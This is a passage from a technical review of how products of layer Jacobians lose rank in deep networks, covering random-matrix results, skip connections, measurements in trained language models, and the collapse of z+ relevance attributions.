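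Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, worked out the consequences for Gaussian matrices with complex entries. If $L$ grows faster than $N$, the exponents converge to fixed, distinct values. If $N$ grows faster than $L$, the large singular values of the product follow the same local statistics as the eigenvalues of a single large random matrix, and no direction is clearly separated from the others. If $N$ and $L$ grow in proportion, the statistics lie between these extremes and depend only on $N/L$. The smallest exponents stay separate at any ratio, but they belong to the weakest directions, which hardly affect a heatmap.

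In the running example, $\sqrt{N/L}$ is about 11, well inside the regime where the top exponents overlap. The exponent gap then understates the distance between the two largest singular values. It implies that $\sigma_1$ is 0.4 percent above $\sigma_2$, but the scaling that Akemann and colleagues give for the top of the spectrum typically puts it about 3 percent above, which is still far too little for $v_1$ to dominate.

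These results are only partly proved. *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* (Hanin and Jiang, 2025) describes the derivations for complex Gaussian matrices as having a physicist's level of rigour, and says that later authors proved some of them. The extension to other matrices is a conjecture with numerical support. Akemann and colleagues simulated products of 250 matrices of size 30 by 30. In one set, the entries were drawn from a few discrete values. In another, neighbouring factors shared a random term and so were not independent. Both sets agreed with the Gaussian formula to within the error they expected at that size. Their longer treatment, *Universality of local spectral statistics of products of random matrices* (2020), argues that the ratio of fluctuation to spacing is what matters. For complex Gaussian matrices, $N/L$ is the square of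 that ratio at the top of the spectrum.

The overall distribution of singular values is on firmer ground. Hanin and Jiang proved that the numbers $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 when $N$ and $L$ are both large, whatever their ratio. They need only independent entries with mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. If the spacing is even, the $i$-th strongest direction has

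$$\sigma_i^2 \approx \left(1 - \frac iN\right)^L \approx e^{-iL/N}.$$

So the number of directions comparable in strength to the strongest is proportional to $N/L$. This number starts to shrink with the first few layers, long before a single direction dominates.

### The loss that comes before collapse

The participation ratio measures this milder loss. A layer's spread, $\rho$, is the variance of its Jacobian's squared singular values divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if the layer stretches all directions equally.

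Let $M$ be the product so far and $J$ the next layer. Write $B = MM^T$ and $W = J^TJ$, and let $\langle X\rangle$ stand for the trace of $X$ divided by $N$. Then the participation ratio of $M$ is $N\langle B\rangle^2/\langle B^2\rangle$. If the layers are very wide and $J$ is randomly oriented relative to $M$, free probability (the theory of large random matrices that do not commute) gives $\langle WB\rangle = \langle W\rangle\langle B\rangle$ and

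$$\langle WBWB\rangle = \langle W^2\rangle\langle B\rangle^2 + \langle W\rangle^2\langle B^2\rangle - \langle W\rangle^2\langle B\rangle^2 .$$

Dividing by $\langle W\rangle^2\langle B\rangle^2$ shows that $N/\mathrm{PR}$ starts at 1 and rises by $\rho$ with every layer. After $L$ similar layers,

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{N}{1 + L\rho}.$$

The same number sets the gap between the exponents $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. After two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $w$ pass through the layer, they span a parallelogram with squared area $(u^TWu)(w^TWw) - (u^TWw)^2$. For a randomly oriented $W$, the second term is on average a fraction $\rho/N$ of the first. Subtracting it lowers $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ below $2\lambda_1$ by half that fraction, so the gap $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ is about $\rho/(2N)$.

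A Gaussian matrix has $\rho = 1$. This value reproduces Newman's gap of $1/(2N)$ and gives a participation ratio of $N/(L+1)$, which is 124 in the running example.

A ReLU layer also has a mask, which at initialization acts like the fair coin tosses in Hanin and Nica's result. The mask's squared slopes are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, which gives the mask a spread of 1. The mask and the weight matrix are two factors of the product, so their spreads add up to $\rho = 2$. The participation ratio falls to $N/(2L+1)$, or 63, and the gap doubles to $1/N$. The usual way to compensate for the zeroed neurons is to double the variance of the weights, which multiplies all singular values by the same factor and does not change $\rho$.

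These results agree with published calculations. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) computes the first two moments of the squared singular values for wide random networks, and those moments give both participation ratios. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018), by the same authors, gives a general formula in which the variance grows in proportion to depth. Each layer adds the spread of the squared slopes plus the spread of the weight matrix's squared singular values.

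| Random layer | Spread $\rho$ | Participation ratio | At $N=4{,}096$, $L=32$ | Exponent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, no activation function | 1 | $N/(L+1)$ | 124 | $1/(2N)$ |
| Gaussian weights, ReLU | 2 | $N/(2L+1)$ | 63 | $1/N$ |
| Orthogonal weights, no activation function | 0 | $N$ | 4,096 | 0 |
| Orthogonal weights, ReLU | 1 | $N/(L+1)$ | 124 | $1/(2N)$ |

A participation ratio of 63 out of 4,096 has a modest effect on heatmaps. The mean squared cosine between two random signals after the backward pass is roughly one over the participation ratio, so a typical cosine is 0.13, compared with 0.016 for two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The backward pass therefore brings the signals closer together but leaves them nearly perpendicular.

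When widths vary within a network, as they usually do, the calculation for Gaussian layers without an activation function gives $1/\mathrm{PR} = \sum_i 1/n_i$, where $n_0$ is the size of the input and $n_i$ the width of layer $i$. A single layer of 64 neurons therefore lowers PR as much as 64 layers of 4,096 neurons each.

### Vanishing, exploding and shattered gradients

Gradients vanish or explode when their length shrinks or grows exponentially with depth. This is a separate problem from collapse. Halving every Jacobian in a 32-layer network divides the gradient by about four billion, but it doesn't change the ratios between singular values, so the rescaled heatmap stays the same. Conversely, a Gaussian network with variance $1/N$ keeps the average squared length of its signals constant at any depth, but still collapses if it is deep enough.

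Hanin and Nica determined how the length behaves when depth and width grow together. For a fixed unit vector and Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the suitably scaled squared length approaches a normal distribution with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$, where

$$\beta = 2\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\ \text{ without an activation function}, \qquad \beta = 5\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\ \text{ with ReLU}.$$

Reciprocal widths appear here because the proof counts paths through the network. Two random paths pass through the same neuron of layer $i$ with probability $1/n_i$, and each shared neuron increases the fluctuations.

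For ReLU layers in the running example, $\beta$ is 0.04, so the length of the signal varies by about 10 percent from one random network to another. In a network as deep as it is wide, $\beta$ is 5. The median squared length is then only 0.08, although the mean is still 1 because a few networks have very large gradients. Fluctuations in length become large at about the same depth-to-width ratio at which one direction starts to dominate. But the theorem applies to only one vector at a time, so it can't be used to determine whether two signals end up in the same direction. Hanin and Nica also leave open how the lengths of several vectors vary together.

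A third problem is shattered gradients, which Balduzzi and colleagues described in 2017. They compared gradients at different inputs and found that in plain networks the correlation between them falls exponentially with depth, until the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections. The exponential decay comes from the ReLUs. Half of the neurons in a layer are active at any one input, but if two inputs activate neurons independently, only a quarter are active at both, so each layer halves the correlation.

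In a collapsed network, different output signals, such as "cat" and "dog", produce the same heatmap for a given photograph. Shattering is a different problem, in which the "cat" heatmap changes completely when the photograph changes slightly. A network can have both problems, because the direction $v_1$ onto which the output signals collapse depends on the masks and therefore on the input.

### Skip connections

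Write the Jacobian of a residual layer as $J = I + \varepsilon G$, where $G$ comes from the added part, or branch. It is a random matrix with mean zero and a mean squared singular value of 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the branch relative to the skip connection. The mean of the squared singular values of $J$ is $1 + \varepsilon^2$. If $\rho_G$ is the spread of the branch on its own, their mean square is $1 + 4\varepsilon^2 + (1+\rho_G)\varepsilon^4$. The spread of the whole layer is therefore

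$$\rho = \frac{2\varepsilon^2 + \rho_G\,\varepsilon^4}{(1+\varepsilon^2)^2}.$$

A skip connection alone does not help much. If $G$ is a single Gaussian matrix and the branch is as strong as the skip ($\varepsilon = 1$), the spread is 3/4, and adding the skip raises the participation ratio in the running example from 124 to 164.

Weak branches make a much larger difference. For small $\varepsilon$, each layer's spread is about $2\varepsilon^2$ and the exponent gap is about $\varepsilon^2/N$. With $\varepsilon^2 = 1/L$, the spreads of all layers add up to about 2 at any depth, and the participation ratio stays near $N/3$. The exact formula gives 1,408 for 32 layers and approaches 1,365 as depth increases. The gap multiplied by the depth is $1/N$, so adding layers never produces collapse as long as $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks as $1/L$.

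*Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues, 2018) supports this calculation. It derives the distribution of singular values for residual networks at initialization, in the limit of large width and depth. The distribution has the same form for every activation function and depends on a single parameter. Similarly, when the branches are weak, the formula for $\rho$ depends only on the total $2\varepsilon^2L$, because the activation function enters through $\rho_G$, which is multiplied by $\varepsilon^4$ and becomes negligible. For example, a branch with two Gaussian matrices and a ReLU between them has $\rho_G = 3$, but with $\varepsilon^2 = 1/32$ the participation ratio changes only from 1,408 to 1,380.

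The other support comes from physics. Akemann and colleagues note that products of matrices close to the identity, with random parts whose variance is proportional to $1/L$, approach a continuous random process as $L$ grows. The resulting equation also describes electrons moving through a disordered wire. Because the product has a limit, its spectrum stops changing with depth.

Real residual networks often fall between the strong-branch and weak-branch cases. Many normalize the running vector before passing it to each branch, so every branch adds a vector of roughly the same size to a total that keeps growing. If the branch outputs are uncorrelated and have the same length as the original input, $\varepsilon^2$ at layer $l$ is about $1/l$. The spreads then add up to roughly $2\log L$, and the participation ratio in the running example is about 620. Under these assumptions, the ratio falls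 with the logarithm of depth, much more slowly than in a plain network.

### The expansion into paths

Multiplying out the residual layers shows where the protection comes from:

$$\prod_{l}(I + \varepsilon G_l) = I + \varepsilon\sum_l G_l + \varepsilon^2\sum_{l>m} G_l G_m + \cdots$$

A signal can take either the skip connection or the branch at each layer, so a network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ paths, or about four billion for 32 layers. The path that skips every branch carries the signal back to the input unchanged.

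With random branches, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up on average. A path through $k$ branches contributes $\varepsilon^{2k}$ out of a total of $(1+\varepsilon^2)^L$. Weighted by these contributions, the number of branches on a path follows a binomial distribution that includes each branch with probability $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. With $L = 32$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the average path goes through 16 branches. With $\varepsilon^2 = 1/32$, it goes through about one, 37 percent of the squared signal bypasses every branch, and only 0.3 percent passes through more than four. The backward signal then behaves as if it had crossed a shallow network, and two output vectors that start perpendicular still have large perpendicular components after the backward pass.

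This affects tests of whether an attribution responds to late weights. With $\varepsilon^2 = 1/32$, only about 3 percent of the squared signal passes through any one branch, so replacing the weights of one late layer barely changes the gradient, even though the product is far from collapse. A small change is the correct result, because that layer also has little effect on the output.

### Avoiding collapse by design

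A network has *dynamical isometry* when all the singular values of its Jacobian product are near 1. Pennington and colleagues contrast this with the weaker condition that the mean squared singular value is 1, which controls only the average length of a signal. Under dynamical isometry, all backward signals keep their lengths and the angles between them, so the direction of the gradient still depends fully on the late layers.

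The simplest way to achieve dynamical isometry is to initialize the weights as random orthogonal matrices, whose spread is zero. But without activation functions, a network of orthogonal layers can only compute a rotation or reflection, and adding activation functions makes the spread nonzero again. ReLU adds 1 to the spread at each layer, so an orthogonal ReLU network loses directions as fast as a Gaussian network without activation functions. Pennington and colleagues proved that a deep ReLU network with Gaussian or orthogonal weights cannot achieve dynamical isometry at any choice of weight scale.

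Activation functions that are nearly linear for small inputs can come close. The hard tanh leaves numbers between $-1$ and 1 unchanged and clips all others to that range. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons is in the unclipped range, each layer with orthogonal weights adds $(1-p)/p$ to the spread. The total over 32 layers is 1 when $p \approx 0.97$, which gives a participation ratio of $N/2$. Pennington and colleagues describe this as making the network imitate an orthogonal linear one. The network preserves late signals at initialization because it is almost linear, whereas a residual network preserves them because its branches are weak.

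They introduced these designs to speed up training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the networks had 200 layers of 400 neurons, so the ratio of depth to width was one half, much higher than in the running example. For networks of this shape, the formula for the participation ratio gives roughly 2 for orthogonal ReLU networks and 1 for Gaussian ones. The formula assumes much wider layers, but by this rough estimate both networks are close to collapse before training begins. The orthogonal tanh networks nearest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks.

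Pennington and colleagues also tracked the participation ratio, divided by $N$, while training orthogonal tanh networks. Networks that started near isometry kept it for some time and then gradually lost it. Those that started with a small deviation from isometry had a higher ratio late in training than those that started with perfect isometry. They also learned fastest and had the best accuracy on new images.

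## Measured Jacobian products in trained language models

Training narrows the Jacobian product far more than the formulas for random weights predict. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians of three trained language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the product of all 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 at initialization to about 42 after 1.41 million training steps, so most of the narrowing comes from training.

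The true drop in effective rank is probably larger than the recorded one. To save computation, they kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step for Llama and for OLMo's long products. This capped the effective rank at 512, so the starting values of 436 and 326 are likely too low. When they computed every singular value for OLMo's last layer at initialization, they got an effective rank of 4,006. For OLMo's whole stack, the recorded value after training is a factor of eight below initialization. They describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, but that compares 42 for the whole trained stack with 4,006 for one layer at initialization.

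### Isolated tokens and averaged inputs

These products leave out all communication between tokens. For each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's hidden vector at every layer. They then passed it through an isolated copy of the layer, as if the sequence contained only that token, and took the derivative. With only one token, attention puts a weight of 1 on that token. The derivative is exact for the isolated layer, but in the real forward pass attention also puts weight on earlier tokens, so the feedforward part of the layer receives a different input.

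Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a backward signal from the last position can reach the last token's embedding only by staying at that position in every layer. A product of single-position Jacobians would describe that route correctly if each Jacobian came from the real context. Signals to every other token have to cross between positions through attention, which the measured products leave out. The products therefore can't show whether a heatmap over a prompt would highlight the same tokens for different outputs.

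In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) estimated the largest singular value of the attention Jacobian over a whole sequence in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. This value exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

It is also unclear which matrices Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied. In an experiment that rescales part of each Jacobian, they used each layer's mean Jacobian over the 1,000 passages. They do not specify whether the main products used means or single passages, but the effective ranks suggest means. Gemma's effective rank was 5.9 in both calculations. The values for the other two models differed somewhat between calculations (6.7 and 7.1 for Llama, about 42 and 55.5 for OLMo), perhaps because the two calculations discarded weak directions in opposite orders.

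A product of mean Jacobians is not the Jacobian for any input, and averaging can create or hide a collapse. Suppose every layer leaves the first of three coordinates unchanged and rotates the other two by 60 degrees, clockwise for half of the inputs and anticlockwise for the rest. For each input, the layers preserve the lengths of signals and the angles between them. But the mean Jacobian halves the second and third coordinates, so the product over ten layers shrinks them by a factor of 1,024 relative to the first. Averaging hides a collapse in the case of the two-neuron matrices $P$ and $N$ from earlier. Multiplying repeated copies of either matrix produces a collapse, but their mean is twice the identity, which loses no information.

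An attribution for a given prompt uses the Jacobians at that prompt, so the figure of 6.7 is indirect evidence about that attribution and could be too high or too low.

### Stretching that eigenvalues do not show

About 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the mean Jacobians come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. Complex eigenvalues don't guarantee that a product of many layers keeps signals apart, although the powers of the rotating matrix $R$, which also has complex eigenvalues, do. A random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows has only about 51 real eigenvalues, so almost 99 percent are complex, yet long products of such matrices collapse.

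The difference is that $R$ is normal. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In a non-normal matrix, the two can be far apart. Take

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $H$ are 1, but $H$ stretches one direction by a factor of 10.1 and shrinks another by the same factor, so its singular value ratio is 102. The stretching and shrinking come entirely from the off-diagonal entry, without which $H$ would be the identity.

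The Schur decomposition writes any square matrix, including a layer's Jacobian, as $J = Q(\Lambda + F)Q^*$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular basis vectors (possibly complex), $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and $F$ has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced $F$ with $cF$ in every layer, multiplied the Jacobians again, and measured the effective rank of the product. Setting $c = 0$ removes the non-normal part $F$, $c = 1$ leaves the trained model's Jacobians unchanged, and $c = 2$ doubles $F$.

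| Model | Trained ($c=1$) | Non-normal part removed ($c=0$) | Non-normal part doubled ($c=2$) | Random basis in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 | 305 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 | not reported |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. In untrained OLMo, changing $c$ made almost no difference. Some increase from removing the non-normal part was expected, and the experiment measured its size. By Weyl's inequality, the product of a matrix's $k$ largest singular values is at least the product of its $k$ largest eigenvalues in absolute value, for every $k$. Setting $F$ to zero makes the two products equal, so it can only make a layer's singular values more even.

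Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing the non-normal part largely eliminates the bottleneck. That seems too strong for Llama, where an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1 percent of the available directions. A random network of the same shape without skip connections or activation functions would keep more directions.

The size of $F$ does not explain the narrowing either. Replacing $F$ with random Gaussian numbers with the same sum of squares raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, higher than with no non-normal part. Gaussian numbers add strength about equally in all directions, while the trained $F$ evidently concentrates its strength in a few.

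### How the layers fit together

The last column of the table comes from a control that separates two causes of collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts kept $\Lambda + F$ in each layer but replaced $Q$ with an independent random basis. This preserves every layer's singular values and randomizes only the relative directions in which consecutive layers stretch.

In Llama, the product has an effective rank of only 16.5 even with random bases, so most of its narrowing comes from how unevenly the individual layers stretch different directions. The learned alignment between layers narrows it by about another factor of two. In OLMo, the effective rank is 305 with random bases and 55.5 with the trained ones, so the narrowing depends mainly on the alignment between layers.

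Their direct measurements of alignment agree with this difference. The overlap between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers was at the random level of 0.016 in Llama and at 0.032 in trained OLMo. Because the measure averages over 64 directions, a single perfectly aligned direction would add 1/64, or about 0.016, which is as much as OLMo's excess over the random level. OLMo's layers could therefore share one strong direction with their neighbours even though the average overlap is low. Llama's overlap leaves much less room for a shared direction, except at the last layer, where it rises to 0.068.

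The alignment in OLMo comes mostly from the branches. With the skip connection subtracted, the overlap averages 0.060 and reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Llama's branches show no such peak, so the peak may be specific to OLMo's architecture or training.

### What an effective rank of 6.7 means for an explanation

The participation ratio of Llama's Jacobian product is at most 6.7, so two random signals have a typical cosine of at least about $\sqrt{1/6.7} \approx 0.39$ after the backward pass. The corresponding value is 0.41 for Gemma and 0.15 for trained OLMo, compared with 0.016 for unrelated vectors.

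A cosine of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees, so signals that started out perpendicular have moved much closer together but are still far from lying along a single line. If about seven directions carried equal strength, the choice of output could still determine how much of each direction the signal contains, as well as its overall size and sign.

This comparison is between different outputs of the same network, such as two candidates for the next token. The effect of late *weights* depends instead on whether the product of the early layers' Jacobians, $J_k \cdots J_1$, has collapsed, but Fernando and Guitchounts report only products that run to the output.

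Still, their results indicate that the effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, as the product is extended from the output toward the input. Skip connections do little to prevent this there. In Llama, the norm of the branch's Jacobian is 96 percent of the norm of the whole layer's Jacobian early in the network and 52 percent late. If the branch is uncorrelated with the skip, the skip accounts for only about 7 percent of the squared norm early and 73 percent late.

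They attribute the steep fall to the large eigenvalues of the early layers, which would amplify a few directions and suppress the rest. The evidence for this is weak. Across layers, the correlation between the largest eigenvalue and the effective rank was $-0.33$, with a p-value of 0.06.

They plot the effective rank for signals that travel only between the output and the middle of the network, but give no number. Given where the steepest fall is, the rank should be well above 6.7. Scores for neurons halfway up the network would then depend more on the choice of output than scores for the input do.

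### Whether the rank limits the number of features

Fernando and Guitchounts' measurements don't support their broader conclusion that this bottleneck sets an upper limit on how many independent features one forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

Effective rank weights directions by strength rather than counting them. If one direction holds 83 percent of the sum of squared singular values and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 6.5, even though all 4,096 directions get through. Each weak direction is about 1/141 as strong as the dominant one, a difference that single-precision arithmetic handles easily. Later layers could read a feature from a weak direction, especially if the feature itself is large.

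The Jacobian also describes only small changes, though it describes those well. Jaca and colleagues shifted a token's embedding by various small amounts and found that the effect on the middle layers grew in proportion to the shift, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 would be exactly linear. At the smallest shifts, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic hid the effect. But replacing one word with another moves the embedding much further than these shifts did. It can change which neurons are active and where attention goes, and the derivative at the original word doesn't describe those changes.

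Even for small changes, the measured product covers only one position in the prompt. A forward pass over 500 tokens starts from 500 embeddings, and attention can bring information from any of them to the last position. A limit on the information carried from one embedding would therefore not apply to the whole pass.

### Growing sensitivity during training

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked how the Jacobians changed during training and included the effects between tokens. Farid used Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, small language models with 6 and 12 layers and public checkpoints from throughout their training. Farid treated each layer as a map on all the hidden vectors of a 16-token prompt and estimated the largest singular value of its Jacobian, then did the same for the whole stack. The results are averages over eight prompts.

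Individual layers became much more sensitive. Farid took the logarithm of each layer's largest singular value and subtracted the growth in the length of the hidden vectors. The resulting exponent, averaged over layers, rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. An exponent of 0.75 means the most sensitive direction grows about twofold relative to the hidden vectors, and 2.32 means about tenfold.

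The stack as a whole changed much less. Its exponent per layer, without the subtraction, went from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and was nearly constant after the first 3 percent of training. In the larger model it went from 0.45 to 0.58. To compare layers with the stack, Farid defines a coherence

$$\kappa = \frac{\log \sigma_{\max}(J_L \cdots J_1)}{\sum_l \log \sigma_{\max}(J_l)} .$$

Coherence equals 1 if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, on output, with the direction the next layer stretches most. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. At 0.36, the six layers together stretch a signal by a factor of about 700, compared with around 90 million if they were perfectly aligned.

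Farid interprets the falling coherence as a loss of alignment between the stretched directions of consecutive layers. This seems to conflict with OLMo, where alignment started at the random level and doubled during training. Coherence can also fall without any change in alignment. In a long stack of randomly oriented layers with 100 dimensions each, coherence is 1 if every layer doubles all directions. If every layer instead stretches one direction tenfold and doubles the other 99, coherence is about 0.34, although the orientation is random in both cases. Signals rarely point along the one strong direction, so they grow only slightly faster through the stack, while the denominator of coherence more than triples. The fall in the Pythia models may therefore reflect layers that stretch more unevenly, which would fit the uneven layers in Llama.

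These measurements can't establish a collapse because they include only the largest singular value. The exponent would be the same whether a stack stretched every direction 700-fold or just one direction.

### Detached Jacobians

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, measured a different matrix, one that reproduces a model's actual output. A normal derivative of a language model does not do this. Multiplying it by the input embeddings gives something other than the output vector, because normalization, activation functions and attention weights all respond to the input. Golden freezes these responses at their values for the given prompt. The normalization divides by a fixed number, each gate has a fixed setting, and the attention weights stay put. What remains is linear, and its derivative is the detached Jacobian. There is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input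 token, and the output vector is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i ,$$

with a relative error of about one in a million in single precision. Golden checked this in several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

For the GELU activation function, freezing the gate replaces the slope $f'(z)$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$, as the basic relevance rule does. The detached Jacobian is therefore closer to a relevance chain than to a gradient. It is exact only for the prompt it was computed on, and it does not predict how the output would respond to a small change.

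Golden measures the dimensionality of the transformation from the input up to layer $k$ by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank falls steadily as $k$ increases. Fernando and Guitchounts report a final value of roughly 1 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and its square, so a stable rank of 3 means a participation ratio between 3 and 9 and a typical cosine between roughly 0.33 and 0.58. A stable rank near 1 means the participation ratio and the typical cosine are also near 1, an almost complete collapse.

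This is the only one of the three studies that reports products from the input to an intermediate layer, the part of the chain that limits the influence of late weights. The stable rank keeps falling up to the last layers, so it has fallen less over the early part than over the whole chain. The matrices include effects between tokens, and each is computed for a single prompt, so averaging over inputs cannot have produced the low rank. But the evidence comes from a few short prompts, such as "The bridge out of Marin is the".

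Random test signals may behave differently from signals for likely next words. Golden translated the strongest output directions for that prompt into tokens and found plausible next words, including "most", the model's actual prediction. A backward signal for a likely next word may therefore start close to $u_1$, the strongest output direction, whereas a random signal would start almost perpendicular to it. If so, the signal for the likely word also ends closer to $v_1$. Explanations for two likely next words could then be more similar than the typical cosine suggests, and these are the words people usually want to compare.

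### The missing measurement

All three studies find that trained models stretch signals very unevenly. Fernando and Guitchounts, like Golden, also find that only a few directions dominate the full product, although one study isolates tokens and the other freezes the nonlinear parts. Neither they nor Farid tested whether changing the weights of late layers changes the input attribution.

A randomization test would replace the weights of the late layers, for example layers 17 to 32 of Llama, with random values and check whether the explanation changes. To measure how much the explanation depends on what those layers learned, one could instead use weights from another checkpoint. Repeating the test with many different starting layers would show the depth at which the explanation stops responding.

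One could also measure the early layers on their own. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the product of their Jacobians would have 409,600 rows and as many columns, but one could compute the CSC measure without forming this matrix by injecting random signals at layer 16 across all token positions. This would include the effects between tokens and use the Jacobians of a single prompt. To address the problem of likely next words, one could repeat the measurement with the signals that the trained late layers send back for two plausible candidates.

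## Relevance rules that keep only positive contributions

The z+ rule sends relevance backward only along positive contributions, so every matrix in its chain has non-negative entries. Under mild conditions, long products of such matrices approach rank one, whatever the network has learned. In a random network 4,096 neurons wide, this collapse takes fewer than ten layers with the z+ rule, compared with tens of thousands for gradients.

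### The z+ rule

In the notation of the basic relevance rule, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(h_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (h_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j, \qquad (a)^+ = \max(0, a).$$

The rule is the same except that it leaves negative contributions out of both the numerator and the denominator. The fractions form a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, and each column still sums to one if neuron $j$ receives at least one positive contribution. Excitation Backpropagation uses this rule, and so does Deep Taylor Decomposition in most layers. The idea is that positive contributions are the evidence for an output. The resulting heatmaps look much cleaner than gradients.

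Dropping the negative contributions also removes the effect of subtraction. In the earlier example with two nearly equal neurons, $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = 1.001x_1 + 0.999x_2$, late layers could still produce a distinctive gradient by computing $b - a$. They can't produce distinctive relevance this way under the z+ rule, because it ignores the $-a$ term. For the input $(2, 1)$, the rule gives 66.7 percent of the relevance to $x_1$ and 33.3 percent to $x_2$, whether the output is $a$, $b$ or $b - a$.

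### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues prove that if a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ approaches a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, then the product $A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n$ approaches a matrix of rank one as $n$ grows.

The proof uses the columns of the matrix product, which span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix on the right replaces each column with a sum of the old columns, weighted by non-negative numbers. The new columns lie inside the old cone, so the largest angle between them cannot grow. The angle must shrink to zero, because if it levelled off above zero, its cosine would have to increase by a fixed factor infinitely often, and a cosine cannot exceed one. Late layers enter the relevance chain on the right, so they can only determine where the result lies inside a cone fixed by the early layers.

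The stated exclusions are slightly too weak. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

at every step. No column is zero and no two are orthogonal, yet the powers of $A$ approach a matrix with columns $(1,0,2)$, $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,0,0)$, which has rank two.

This counterexample does not apply to the z+ rule, because the columns of its matrices sum to one. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all rows, of the smaller of the two entries. Non-negative columns are orthogonal exactly when their overlap is zero. If every pair of columns overlaps by at least $q$, multiplying by the matrix shrinks the total absolute difference between any two signals with the same sum to at most $1-q$ times its previous value. So if no two columns of the limit matrix are orthogonal, these differences decay to zero exponentially, and all columns of the product approach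 a single vector $c$. In the limit, the product maps any relevance vector to $c$ times the vector's sum. The rule conserves that sum, which equals the score $S$, so late layers affect the result only through $S$.

If randomizing the last layer makes the score negative, the whole heatmap changes sign. Sixt and colleagues saw this happen with the z+ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition, so they compared each new heatmap with both the original and its inverted copy and reported the higher similarity.

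Convolutions slow the collapse because two neurons' columns overlap only if the neurons take input from overlapping parts of the image. With 1×1 kernels, only neurons at the same position overlap, so the signal collapses separately at each position. With 3×3 kernels, the overlap spreads as the signal passes through more layers. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input, so the collapse is global from the start.

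### A bound for each layer

Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1957 that a matrix with strictly positive entries brings signals together at a guaranteed rate. Distances here are in Hilbert's metric,

$$d(x, y) = \log \max_{i,j} \frac{x_i\, y_j}{x_j\, y_i},$$

which ignores the lengths of two positive vectors and is zero only if they point the same way. Non-negative matrices never increase this distance, as *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products* (2026) shows for vectors with zeros in the same places. For a strictly positive matrix $A$, Lemmens and Nussbaum (2013), in *Birkhoff's version of Hilbert's metric and its applications in analysis*, give the contraction factor as

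$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{4}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log \max_{i,j,p,q} \frac{a_{pi}\, a_{qj}}{a_{pj}\, a_{qi}} .$$

For the matrix $P$ with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the largest ratio is 4, so $\Delta = \log 4$ and the factor is 1/3. *A New Proof of Hopf's Inequality Using a Complex Extension* (Han and Han, 2019) proves Eberhard Hopf's inequality, which states that the second-largest eigenvalue is at most this factor times the largest. The eigenvalues of $P$ are 3 and 1, so their ratio equals this limit. An older bound by Alexander Ostrowski gives a weaker limit of 3/5.

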